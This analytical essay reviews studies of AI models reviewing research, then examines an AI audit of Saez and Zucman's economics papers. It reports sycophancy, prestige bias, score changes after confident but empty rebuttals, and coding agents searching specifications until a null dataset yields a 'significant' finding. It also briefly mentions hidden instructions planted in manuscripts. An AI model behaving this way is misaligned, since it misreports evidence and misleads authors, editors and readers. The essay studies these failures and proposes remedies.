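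With a neutral prompt, the model gave rival paradigms similar scores in most cases. That is encouraging, but equal scores are fair only if the articles were equally good, and nobody had measured their quality. The experiments also used one older model and did not give it the full articles.

In a later study, *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) looked for preferences that appear without such prompting. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals. Both tended to give higher scores to work on genes, cells and viruses, and lower scores to surveys and studies of patients. With GPT-OSS-120B, the word "questionnaire" appeared in the titles or abstracts of 5.3 percent of low-scoring articles and 1.8 percent of high-scoring ones. "Retrospective", which usually describes a study of existing records,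 appeared in 7.3 and 3.7 percent respectively. Many such differences remained when Thelwall compared articles within the same journal.

These patterns might reflect real differences in quality. A quick survey of students at one university is often weaker evidence than a careful laboratory experiment, and human experts in the UK's national assessment also tended to give qualitative research lower scores. However, the two models disagreed systematically. Compared with GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 3 gave relatively high scores to randomised trials and to research that used machine learning, so at least one of the models must be over- or underrating these kinds of study. This comes closest to testing whether models favour one research design over another, but the trials also covered different subjects from the other articles, so the models may not have been responding to the design.

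The strongest pattern was in wording rather than design. The word "we" appeared in the titles or abstracts of 55.5 percent of the articles that GPT-OSS-120B scored high and 39.1 percent of those it scored low. Fields differ in how often researchers write "we", so a model that rewards the style could favour one field's methods without evaluating them.

A preference for familiar methods could also affect which alternatives a critique recommends. In *Thinking Like a Scientist?*, Carlon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of 1,000 recent computer-science papers and asked three leading models how to study them. They compared the suggestions with the papers' methods, including the AI models used in their experiments. By a count that gives little weight to rare choices, the papers used 1,232 different AI models, while the suggestions included only 59 to 96. The three models'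 preferences were also generally closer to one another than to the papers' choices.

Carlon and colleagues gave the models only a research question, so a narrow range of first suggestions is not surprising. The researchers also did not judge whether the suggestions were good. But a critic who writes that the authors "should have used" another method is making the same kind of suggestion. If economics is similar, models will mostly recommend the few methods that are already popular, and an author who asks a second model will often get the same recommendation.

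## How the author's framing and identity change the critique

A model that treats every party and school of thought alike may still criticise the same tariff study harshly for one user and gently for another. The difference may arise because one user wrote "this is my paper", because the title page names a famous economist, or because the authors answered the first critique with an indignant letter. These are all examples of author framing, which is any signal in a text or request about who wrote the text, how good it is or what verdict someone hopes for. Some authors manipulate AI reviewers deliberately, for example by hiding instructions in a manuscript, but framing can also change a critique without anyone intending it.

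Part of the effect comes from sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers have variously used the word for agreeing with a false claim, praising the user too much and withholding criticism. Withholding criticism is probably the most harmful of these for an author who wants a critique, because the author can't see which objection is missing.

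### Why models defer

After a model has learned to continue text, its developers show people pairs of replies to the same request and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first so that its replies get high predicted ratings. Suppose the tariff study's author asks for comments and the model produces two replies. One explains that a difference between regions can't yield a national total. The other praises the careful design and suggests a clearer abstract. If raters choose the second reply more often than it deserves, training makes the model more likely to praise the next study.

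Sharma and colleagues showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that such ratings do reward agreement. In existing data where people chose between replies, they were more likely to choose one that matched the user's views. Both people and the models that predict their choices sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic reply above a correct one.

Approval can't explain everything, though, because no user is obviously pleased when a model marks down a paper from an obscure university. In such cases the model is probably relying on associations in its training text. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, looked for such associations by having an OpenAI model write 8,000 CVs for invented academics. The model gave tenure far more often to those at Harvard and Stanford than to those at two little-known public universities. In reality, tenure is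 more common at universities that do less research.

An editor with no time to read a paper might reasonably consider where it came from. Even a referee who reads it closely can't see how carefully the authors cleaned their data, and the authors' past record may be some guide to that. But whether 1.2 percent of ten million workers is a national job loss depends only on the argument, so the authors' university should not affect that objection.

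Developers have tried to reduce sycophancy since 2023. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic report in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The share rose to 25 percent when the subject was relationships and 38 percent when it was spirituality. Sycophancy in newer models seems to depend heavily on the subject, though asking for personal guidance is different from asking for a critique of a text.

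### When the user claims or praises the text

Sharma and colleagues also asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematical problems. They kept each text the same but added to some requests that the user really liked it, really disliked it, had written it or had not written it. The assistants generally gave more positive feedback when users said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative feedback when users said they disliked it or had not written it. Whether a user likes or wrote an argument has no bearing on whether it is valid.

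Those assistants are now three years old, and a newer experiment suggests that a mild hint about the preferred conclusion may have little effect on a model that has to do the analysis itself. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex, two models that write and run code on their own. They ran each agent 20 times on the data on immigration and support for social policies that the 73 human teams had used. They then repeated the runs with a prompt saying that the agent was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces this support.

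The average estimates hardly moved. The number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. In Thelwall's experiments, by contrast, describing a rival belief in the prompt was enough to lower GPT-4o-mini's scores. The newer models may be less suggestible, or having to run regressions may have kept them closer to the data. In both cases the belief belonged to a role the model was playing, which is a different signal from a user writing "I've worked on this for two years and I'm proud of it".

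### How confidently the paper is written

A paper's tone can also affect its score. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 100 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, split equally among four categories, from rejected papers to those chosen for talks. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 scored each paper out of 10. The researchers then altered one thing at a time and measured how much the average score changed.

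| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Key claims reworded cautiously | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Key claims reworded neutrally | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Key claims reworded boldly | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Prompt says the paper comes from a world-leading lab | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Prompt says it comes from a lesser-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Author sends a confident rebuttal with no evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |

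All the shifts except the two for neutral wording were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that AI referees penalise caution and do not reward boldness. That describes Gemini 2.5 fairly well, but GPT 5.1 lowered its scores almost as much for bold wording as for cautious wording, so it may penalise any marked departure from the usual tone of a paper.

Rewording also changes what a paper claims. "The tariff may have cost up to 120,000 jobs" is a weaker claim than "the tariff cost 120,000 jobs", so a referee could fairly score it lower for importance. It is also easier to defend, so a critique of the reasoning should be milder. If a single score combines importance with soundness, nobody can tell whether a model has wrongly marked the paper down for cautious wording.

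Papers whose main contribution is to expose failures, risks or limitations may face a similar disadvantage. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers may score them lower than papers proposing a method, even when experts had scored the two about the same. Most of the human-written papers that still scored low after several rounds of revision were of this type. If the same is true in economics, a paper showing that regional comparisons give misleading national totals would get a lower score than an equally good paper that uses a regional comparison.

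### Famous names and institutions

In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiment of this kind in economics. They took 330 published papers, three from each of 110 journals, and removed the authors' names. They then made 26 other versions of each paper. Ten carried the names of leading economists, half of them women, ten carried randomly generated names, and six named a university but no author. Four models, acting as referees for a top journal, rated every version from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

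GPT-4o mini rated a paper 0.39 points higher when it carried the name of a leading male economist than when it was anonymous. That difference is about two thirds of the standard deviation of the model's ratings in the study's main experiment, and larger than its average gap between papers from the 25 highest-ranked journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 also gave higher ratings to papers with famous economists' names, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. In the three models that showed this effect, it was smaller for famous women than for famous men. Randomly generated names made no significant difference. All four models gave higher ratings to papers from MIT and Harvard, and Gemma 3 also gave lower ratings to papers from universities in Singapore, Thailand and South Africa.

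Howell and colleagues found much smaller effects with a different design. They gave GPT-4o-mini ten recent articles from the journal *PNAS*, each attributed to one of 40 invented authors at Harvard, Stanford, Bridgewater State, or California State University, Stanislaus, and repeated every combination 50 times. When the model played a journal editor, it scored papers from the two lesser-known universities about 1 percent lower, and 1.7 percent lower in the social sciences. When it played a referee, it recommended rejecting them slightly more often (7.2 percent of the time instead of 6.7), but that difference was only just significant.

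Howell and colleagues found that naming an author cut the referee's recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average rate. However, the anonymous condition had only 500 responses, so 1.7 points is about nine rejections. By these estimates, even a paper from Bridgewater State was less likely to be rejected than the same paper without an author. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a low-prestige label reduced scores sharply. The wording may explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues told the model that the institution was lesser-known, while Howell and colleagues only gave its name.

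The only real names Pataranutaporn and colleagues used were those of famous economists, and the rest were invented, so they can't tell whether models favour fame or any real economist. Their earlier draft included lesser-known economists, and models rated the prominent ones higher, which suggests that fame matters.

Human referees have the same weakness, possibly to a greater degree. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers invited 3,300 people to review a finance manuscript by a Nobel laureate and an early-career researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 22.6 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48.2 percent of those who saw no name and 65.4 percent of those who saw only the early-career researcher's name. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn against comparing these results directly with their own, because the manuscript was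 unpublished, while the papers they used had all passed peer review.

The two name experiments used old models, but newer models can still be sensitive to irrelevant cues. In October 2026, Popov asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing quality of four documents from 0 to 10 (*Same Text, Different Filename*, 2026). Popov had written all four, which included an economics exam answer and a passage from a book. Between requests, Popov changed only the filename, which was either neutral or attributed the document to Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model scored each combination of document and filename 152 times.

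The filename typically moved the average score by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, but it could affect a single document much more. Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score for the book passage varied by up to 0.85 points depending on the filename, nearly half the gap between its best- and worst-rated documents. Gemini 4 Argon gave the exam answer 0.24 points more when it came from Chen than from Sergey, but gave the book passage 0.35 points less. These differences almost cancelled out over all four documents. A journal that checked only for average bias against Chinese names would therefore find almost none, even though the name had changed the scores of individual papers.

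The effect of the filename also depended on how the model received the text. In a small follow-up, Claude's name in the filename raised the exam answer's score from 3.56 to 4.25 when Popov put the text in the request, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when the model opened an uploaded file. This suggests that the results of a bias test in one piece of software may not apply to another that uses the same model. Popov asked the model to score writing quality without explanation, so the results don't show that a filename would change a reasoned critique.

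All these experiments mainly measure scores, and a score can change while the list of faults stays the same. *PaperAnchor* (2026) shows how loosely the two can be connected. The researchers altered one or five numbers in a paper's text so that they contradicted the rest of it. AI reviewers often quoted the altered numbers but barely lowered the score. Claude Haiku, the smallest of the three models, gave the same score even to versions with no experiments section and no tables. A paper credited to MIT might therefore get a higher score and the same objections. That would matter to an editor choosing papers but hardly to a reader checking one. Howell and colleagues did count the model's comments, and found only weak evidence that papers from lesser-known universities received more.

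### When the author argues back

Authors can usually reply to a referee, and a model acting as a referee should withdraw an objection if the reply shows that it was wrong. After each review, Wang and colleagues sent the model a rebuttal that confidently disputed its criticisms but contained no new evidence. Scores rose by 0.53 points on average and never fell. The article gives the share of papers whose scores rose as 81 percent in one place and 89 percent in another. Scores rose as much for rejected papers as for those chosen for talks.

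This is strong evidence that a confident reply can get a better score from these two models. It doesn't show how well they tell good replies from bad ones, because the experiment included no sound rebuttals for comparison. Suppose a model withdraws 80 percent of its mistaken objections after a sound reply and 75 percent of its correct objections after an empty one. Its withdrawals would then be almost useless for judging who is right. If the second figure were 5 percent, its readiness to withdraw mistaken objections would be a strength.

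In an earlier test that Wang and colleagues cite, models changed their answers in 58 percent of cases when people challenged them. Most of the changes were improvements, and in only 15 percent of cases did a model change a correct answer to an incorrect one.

Bare assertion can sway human referees too. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) examined how authors' replies related to changes in referees' scores. Clarifications backed by evidence were associated with higher scores, but so were replies that simply agreed or disagreed. Vague or evasive replies tended to leave scores unchanged. These associations don't show that the replies caused the changes, since authors may have disagreed without explanation mainly when the referee had made an obvious mistake. The referee's first score and the other referees' scores were also among the most important predictors.

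### When the user asks for faults

A user can push a model in the other direction just as easily. If asked to "find ten serious errors in this tariff study", a model is likely to list ten even if the study has only two. It may reach ten by calling an unusual control variable an error, or by presenting an objection to the study's method as a mistake.

The closest experiments concern models that analyse data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave coding agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54 percent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88 percent. An agent that chose one test in advance would do so 5 percent of the time. If it ran *k* independent tests and reported the best, its chance of finding at least one significant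 result would be

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

which is 54 percent for 15 tests and 88 percent for 41. The agents' real tests were not independent, but the comparison gives an idea of how much searching the request set off.

An agent told to find faults can search in the same way. It can drop regions from the tariff study, change the control variables or move the start date until the effect on employment disappears, then report that the finding is fragile. The report would be accurate about that version, but a reader who didn't know how many other versions had preserved the effect could easily think the study much weaker than it is.

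In further runs, Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly told the agents to choose, from defensible analyses, the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, while Codex's rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates changed little, so the main difference was in what it concluded from them. The agent did what the user asked, but someone who reads the conclusion may not know what the request was.

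*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports a similar test on published studies, some of which the agents could not reproduce because data or code was missing. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Code correctly said so in all of these cases and Codex in 90 percent. When the prompt pushed them towards a particular result, Claude Code's rate fell to 70 percent and Codex's to 60 percent. Across all the tasks, however, this prompt did not make either agent less accurate, and Codex's accuracy rose from 62 to 74 percent.

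None of these experiments included a request to find faults in someone else's paper, so they support the claim about harsh critiques only indirectly. Asking for more faults probably has much the same effect as lowering the reporting threshold did in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, where recall and false alarms both rose.

### Why method objections change most easily

Suppose the tariff study answers two objections with equal confidence and no evidence. The first objection is that the text gives 2.1 percent and the table gives 1.2. The model can check both numbers again, and the confidence of the answer doesn't change them. The second is that a regional difference can't give a national total. The model can check whether the answer rules out the example in which jobs only move between regions.

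The third objection is that the authors should have built a structural economic model. The authors answer that such models rest on guesswork and that leading journals publish regional comparisons all the time. Many qualified economists would agree with them, so the language model can withdraw its objection without saying anything false, but it could also have truthfully kept it. Because no fact settles the matter, the user's tone or the authors' reputation can determine whether the language model withdraws the objection.

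The same freedom makes method objections the easiest to produce on request. A language model can't honestly find a wrong sum in a paper that has none, but it can always name a method the paper didn't use. It can give one user a harsh critique of a structural economic model by objecting that the assumptions are untestable, then give another user a harsh critique of a regional comparison by objecting that it has no structural economic model. Each critique would sound principled, and only someone who saw both would notice that the standard had changed.

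Alizadeh and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The agents had to calculate their estimates from data, and these estimates changed little under pressure. Turning dozens of mixed estimates into a verdict of "support" or "no support" required judgement, and Claude Code's verdicts changed almost completely. Anthropic's figures fit it too, since sycophancy was most common in conversations about spirituality, where few claims can be checked. Sycophancy is also harder to measure in such areas. The Decoder reported on a study of 11 models that too readily endorsed users' actions and views of themselves, and noted that researchers can't detect this kind of sycophancy by comparing the replies with an objective truth.

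Still, no experiment described so far has sorted objections by type and then applied the same pressure to each type. Researchers could do this with existing reviews by taking objections that economists from two schools had already classified, answering each with the same empty rebuttal, and counting how often the model withdrew the objection. The explanation would be wrong if models withdrew objections about checkable errors as readily as objections about method.

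### Hiding the author

Removing names, universities and informative filenames is the simplest and best-supported remedy, and both Pataranutaporn et al. and Howell et al. recommend it. It is also probably more dependable than telling a model to ignore the author, since Howell et al. cite earlier research in which instructions to be fair reduced bias only superficially or unreliably.

A model may still recognise who wrote a paper after the names are removed. Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six of the ten articles in their study, although the journal had published them after the model's training data ended. Drafts and press coverage had already revealed the titles and authors. The model stopped recognising the articles only after the researchers changed the titles and abstracts. Economists often circulate working papers for years, so deleting the title page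 of a well-known one will do little to hide who wrote it. A user can test this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to guess the author.

Popov suggests averaging scores from several models and many runs. Averaging helps where the models' biases differ, as they did for many of the filenames, but it can't remove a bias they share. In a second experiment with 90 AI-written texts, all three of Popov's judges scored files labelled with an AI's name 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than files labelled with a person's. An average of the three would be too low by about the same amount. Rerunning one model with the same filename wouldn't help either, because each run would have the same bias.

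### Asking for both sides

Even when a study's authorship is hidden, the user's own wishes can still influence the critique. To counter this, a user can ask for the best case against the study in one conversation and the best case for it in another. An objection deserves more attention if the model still concedes it while defending the study. In the tariff example, a competent defender would have to give up the figure of 120,000 jobs, but would not have to accept that regional comparisons are worthless.

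The experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues gives some idea of what paired prompts can reveal. A user who compared Claude Code's verdicts under the neutral and slanted requests would have learned that they depended mainly on the wording, while Codex's verdicts would have looked much more stable. The researchers didn't try a request slanted the other way or test whether objections raised under both requests are more often correct. A model can also miss the same error, or concede the same popular but mistaken objection, in both conversations.

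### Fixing the standard in advance

A rubric or decision rule can leave less room for a verdict to drift. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code's plans included an explicit rule for the verdict in 11 of 20 ordinary runs, but in only 8 of the 20 runs with the slanted request. They attribute the change in verdicts mainly to these missing rules, but their counts suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. Of the 20 slanted runs, 18 supported the hypothesis and only 12 had no rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also supported it. In one of those runs, the agent had favored a looser rule than its main analysis called for, and in another it stretched its threshold for significance.

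A rule therefore offers weak protection if the model writes it after reading what the user wants. The user should set the rule beforehand and apply it to every study unchanged. For instance, the user could require the model to give an example for every reasoning gap and name a school for every method objection. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test rules set by the user, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

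For critiques that rerun a study's data, Gunsilius and colleagues developed a correction that does not depend on the agent's honesty. They reset the agent and run it again on many random parts of the data. Then they compare how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable with how often it chooses that analysis overall. Call this ratio λ. If there is no real effect, a valid test gives a *p*-value of *x* or less with probability *x*, and it follows from Bayes' rule that

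$$\Pr(p \le x \mid \text{analysis chosen}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{analysis chosen} \mid p \le x)}{\Pr(\text{analysis chosen})} \cdot x = \lambda x$$

An agent that ignores the results when choosing an analysis has a λ of 1, and its *p*-values need no correction. In one application, GPT-6 Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, although it had explicitly tried to limit its searching. A λ of 2.42 would raise a reported *p*-value of 0.03 to 0.073. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to about 5 percent.

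The method requires many runs and assumes that the agent's way of choosing is stable. It applies to claims that an effect exists, whereas a hostile auditor will often claim that one has disappeared. The same replays could still show whether the auditor tends to pick whichever version makes the effect disappear.

Remedies for empty rebuttals have less evidence behind them. Wang and colleagues propose recording every score change during an exchange and passing the case to a person if the total drift is large, but they did not test this. An editor could also give the original objection and the author's reply to a fresh model, without names or scores, and ask which passage or number in the reply answers the objection. If none does, the objection should stand.

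## The AI audit of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman

In October 2026, an anonymous author published an AI audit of 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists at the University of California, Berkeley. Saez and Zucman, often with Thomas Piketty, study how income, wealth and taxes are distributed, and their estimates are central to the case for taxing the very rich more. According to the audit's website, the papers contain 2,035 problems, including 147 serious enough to change a headline number, and 97 percent of the larger errors with a clear direction exaggerate what the papers claim.

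Economists disagreed about how to do this kind of research long before the audit, so some of the 2,035 problems are one side's position in that dispute. Others are mistakes that anyone would acknowledge.

### The dispute over top incomes

Piketty, Saez and Zucman estimate that the share of US income going to the top 1 percent has risen sharply since about 1980. Gerald Auten of the US Treasury and David Splinter of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation use the same tax data but find that the top 1 percent's share after taxes has stayed fairly flat over the long run.

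Tax returns leave out much of the nation's income, so both teams have to estimate who received the missing income. Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* reproduces Splinter's side of the argument about several of these estimates.

One decision is how to allocate income that people hide from the tax authorities. Suppose a business owner earns $1 million but reports a loss of $50,000. The owner ranks near the bottom by reported income but near the top by true income. Piketty, Saez and Zucman assign hidden income in proportion to the positive income that people report, so this owner would get none of it and the missing money would go to people who reported a lot. According to Splinter, this rule gives about half of hidden business income to the top 1 percent by reported income, and adds about 1.5 percentage points to the top 1 percent's recent share of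 all income. Splinter cites Andrew Johns and Joel Slemrod's 2012 study of tax audits, which attributed only 5 percent of underreporting to that group. When Johns and Slemrod ranked people by true income instead, the top 1 percent accounted for 27 percent. Auten and Splinter's figure on that basis is 16 percent.

Researchers also have to decide how to treat companies that changed their legal form. Profits kept inside an ordinary corporation don't appear on its owners' personal tax returns, but the profits of a "pass-through" business do. When many closely held companies became pass-throughs, their owners' reported incomes rose even if the businesses earned no more, so a researcher has to estimate how much income was missing from their returns in earlier years.

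Piketty, Saez and Zucman also have a good argument. Wealth has become more concentrated, and they expect the top 1 percent's share of capital income to rise with its share of wealth over the long run. Splinter replies that the two shares can diverge. The US central bank's interest rate fell from 9 percent in 1989 to 2 percent in 2019. If bonds worth $100 million paid those rates, their owner's yearly income would have dropped from $9 million to $2 million with no loss of wealth. He adds that his and Auten's estimates, with pass-through businesses included, show the top 1 percent's share of capital income (excluding housing) rising by 5 percentage points over those years.

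Evidence can settle parts of this dispute. For example, anyone with the tax-audit data can check whether the proportional rule matches them. But audits miss some hidden income, and nobody has data on who received it. An AI auditor that treated Auten and Splinter's choices as correct would find an error in every paper that uses Piketty, Saez and Zucman's choices, and the error would nearly always exaggerate inequality, while an auditor with the opposite view would find the errors in Auten and Splinter's work.

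### How the agents worked

Two AI agents audited each paper separately, one running on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on GPT-6 Astra. According to the site's description, each agent obtained the paper, its appendices and its data, then recalculated the main numbers from the authors' files and, where possible, from original sources such as tax statistics and national accounts. The agents also checked whether cited works supported the claims they were cited for, and questioned the assumptions behind each conclusion.

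A third agent tried to refute every problem that the first two had reported and discarded the ones it refuted. It also looked for problems that both had missed, then graded the remaining problems as major, moderate or minor. A major problem materially changes a core number. A moderate one affects secondary results or changes a core result modestly. A minor one is a slip in arithmetic or presentation.

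This is a better procedure than asking one model for a list of faults, because recalculation and attempted refutation should both remove some false alarms. But the third agent's two jobs, trying to refute reported problems and adding new ones, fit together badly. The description mentions no attempt to refute the problems the agent added. It also omits the share of reports the agent rejected, which would help readers judge how strict the agent was.

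The site lists "147 serious enough to change a headline number", followed by "69% of papers have at least one". The 69 percent almost certainly refers to the 147 serious problems, because the papers average about 15 problems each and nearly every paper must have had at least one of some kind. That would be about 95 papers with an average of one and a half serious problems each. EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) instead took the figure to mean that 69 percent of the papers had at least one issue of any kind.

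### The British wealth tax

One of the audit's major findings concerns a short paper, *Taxing Extreme Wealth in the United Kingdom*, in which Tippet and Zucman (2026) propose that households with more than £100 million pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. Income tax counts towards this minimum, so a household that already pays 0.2 percent of its wealth in income tax would owe another 1.8 percent. Tippet and Zucman estimate that about 946 households have that much wealth, and they assume that all of them pay 0.2 percent now. The tax would then raise £11.57 billion, or £10.41 billion after they subtract 10 percent for avoidance and evasion.

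The audit's objection is that households worth between £100 million and £1 billion pay much more than 0.2 percent. According to the audit, the study that Tippet and Zucman cite assumes 1.2 percent for this group, so these households would owe only another 0.8 percent. EconoTimes reports that the audit's estimate on that basis is about £8.01 billion.

Tippet and Zucman's own text supports the objection. They write that 0.2 percent is an average and that households nearer the £100 million line "often face considerably higher effective rates". They use this to reassure readers that many of these households would owe only a small extra amount. If so, the tax can't also collect the full 1.8 percent from them. This is a gap in reasoning that economists should acknowledge whether they favour or oppose wealth taxes.

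The audit's figure of £8.01 billion also looks plausible. If 1.8 percent of the households' wealth is £11.57 billion, their total wealth is about £643 billion. Write *W* for the part that belongs to households worth less than £1 billion. They would pay one percentage point less than Tippet and Zucman assume, so if the audit kept the 10 percent deduction, revenue in billions of pounds would be

$$0.9 \times (11.57 - 0.01\,W) = 8.01$$

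which gives a *W* of about £267 billion. The paper puts the wealth of the richest 300 households at just over 16 percent of GDP, or roughly £500 billion. That leaves about £140 billion for the other 646 households, whose average wealth would be a little over £200 million. The remaining £127 billion or so would have to belong to members of the top 300 who are worth less than £1 billion, which is about a quarter of that group's wealth and entirely possible.

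However, £8 billion isn't the correct answer either. Tippet and Zucman point out that Britain has no data linking the very rich to the income tax they pay, so they use rates from France, the United States and the Netherlands. Their appendix tests other values for the 0.2 percent, so they acknowledged that the assumption was uncertain. The finding shows that their main estimate conflicts with their own account of who pays what. It lowers the estimated revenue by nearly a quarter but leaves most of the case for the tax intact.

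The same paper has some errors that can be confirmed by checking alone. Tippet and Zucman write that £10.41 billion would reduce a deficit of £33.9 billion to £23.9 billion, but the correct result is £23.49 billion. In one sentence they project wealth "by 2026" when they mean 2036. Both errors would be minor under the audit's grading, and neither affects the argument.

The abstract may contain a different kind of reasoning gap. In it, Tippet and Zucman write that the usual criticisms of wealth taxes "do not hold", including the criticism that rich people's assets may be illiquid, meaning hard to turn into cash for a yearly tax bill. According to the audit, they never examine this problem. The paper discusses objections under eight headings, and none of them names illiquid assets.

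### Who pays the corporate tax?

The audit's main finding on another paper, *Distributional tax analysis in theory and practice*, is an objection to its method. Saez and Zucman assign all corporate tax to the companies' owners, while US government agencies assume that some of it falls on workers, because companies that pay more tax may invest less and pay lower wages.

Suppose a company pays $30 million in corporate tax. Saez and Zucman count all of it as tax paid by the company's owners. An agency that assigned a quarter of the tax to workers would count $22.5 million as paid by the owners. If the government then abolished the tax, the owners' measured tax would fall by $7.5 million more under Saez and Zucman's method. Corporate taxes took a far larger share of business owners' profits in the 1950s than they do now, so the choice of method affects how much the tax rate of the rich seems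 to have fallen.

According to the audit, the top 1 percent's tax rate fell by 13 percentage points under Saez and Zucman's method and by 8 to 10 points under the agencies' rules. Saez and Zucman's abstract gives a decline from about 50 percent in the early 1950s to 32 percent in 2021, or 18 points, so the audit's figure presumably covers a different period or a narrower set of taxes.

Saez and Zucman defend assigning the corporate tax to companies' owners. They argue that the tax creates a gap between what a company earns on its capital and what its owners keep, and that owners decide how much capital to supply based on what they keep. Assigning the tax to owners therefore describes the incentives people face. They add that this method matches national accounts, which count profits before tax as income from capital, and that it needs no assumptions about how people respond to taxes. They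 call the agencies "conceptually inconsistent" for assuming that companies pass part of the corporate tax on to workers but that taxes have no effect on GDP.

They also concede that their method can't show whether middle-class wages would have been higher in the 1950s if corporate taxes had been lower. An economist has good reason to prefer the agencies' approach, despite its inconsistencies, for working out who would be better off without the tax, and Saez and Zucman's for describing taxes as they are.

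The audit's summary states clearly how much the result depends on this choice, which is useful to know. But counting the choice among 2,035 "problems" suggests that Saez and Zucman made a mistake, and they had already told readers that the method matters. The audit also found that they put the fall under the agencies' approach at only 7 points. If the audit's figure of 8 to 10 points is right, they overstated how much depends on their own convention, and their conclusion that the rich pay lower rates than in the 1950s is stronger than they suggested.

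### Gaps that need the data

Readers can sort some findings from the audit's summary but can't confirm them without the papers' data. One concerns a July 2026 working paper on offshore wealth by Zucman and three co-authors. They report that before 2013 growing richer was linked to sending money to tax havens, and that the link then disappeared. According to the audit, they never tested whether the difference between the two periods was statistically significant, and their own numbers show that it wasn't.

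This is a common mistake. Suppose the estimated link was 0.20 before 2013 and 0.05 afterwards, each with a standard error of 0.08. The earlier estimate is statistically significant, because it is two and a half times its standard error, and the later one is not. It is tempting to conclude that something changed. But the change is 0.15, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.08^2} \approx 0.11$$

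so the change is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce one at least that large about 18 percent of the time. If the paper's tables are like this, its conclusion has a reasoning gap that statisticians of any persuasion would recognise. The audit fairly adds that the pattern points the same way in every version of the analysis.

*Real-Time Inequality*, which Saez and Zucman wrote with Thomas Blanchet and others, describes a method for estimating who gains from economic growth before tax data are available. The audit's main finding is that the estimates the team published during the pandemic showed inequality before taxes and benefits barely changing, while later tax data showed that the top 1 percent had gained a lot and the bottom half had lost ground. Anyone can check this by comparing the estimates with the later data. The flaw is that the paper concludes the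 method works well in recessions without reporting this record. The audit also credits the method with accurately estimating the effect of government aid.

An even simpler finding is that the paper's monthly wealth series puts the stock-market crash of March 2020 in January and makes it much milder than it was. A reader with a chart of share prices can check this in minutes.

### Why nearly all the errors point one way

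The site's best-known figure comes from a tally of major and moderate problems, sorted by what the paper argues and by whether correcting the problem would weaken or strengthen its headline result.

| What the paper argues | Errors that overstate the claim | Errors that understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is greater, or growing more quickly | 188 | 6 |
| Rich people pay low tax rates, or lower ones than other people | 45 | 0 |
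| Taxing wealth or billionaires would bring in more money or be more effective | 133 | 4 |
| People evade more tax and keep more wealth offshore | 79 | 1 |
| The best top tax rate is a higher one | 37 | 1 |
| Companies shift more of their profits to low-tax countries | 70 | 1 |
| Anything else | 151 | 6 |
| Total | 703 | 19 |

Of the 722 errors, 703 (97.4 percent) overstate the paper's claim. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, chance could not produce such a split. Something systematic produced it. The authors may have bent their results towards their politics, which could be part of the explanation, but several other explanations deserve as much attention.

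The grading may have undercounted errors that made a paper's result look too weak. According to the site, the third agent graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim, and correcting such an error would strengthen the claim. Suppose a coding mistake in the steel tariff study had hidden some of the job losses, so that the true regional difference was 1.5 percent instead of 1.2. This should count as a major problem, because the definition covers any material change to a core number. But an agent looking for what undermines the paper might well call it minor, and the tally leaves out minor problems.

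Many criticisms, such as a missing significance test, an untested assumption or a noisy estimate, can also make a claim less certain but cannot show that it was too modest. Only a recalculated number can show that a claim was either overstated or understated. Suppose 600 of the 722 problems were doubts and 122 were recalculations. All 19 of the understating errors would be among the recalculations, so 103 of the 122, or 84 percent, would overstate the claim. That is still a large majority, but well below 97 percent. The site could test this by publishing the split.

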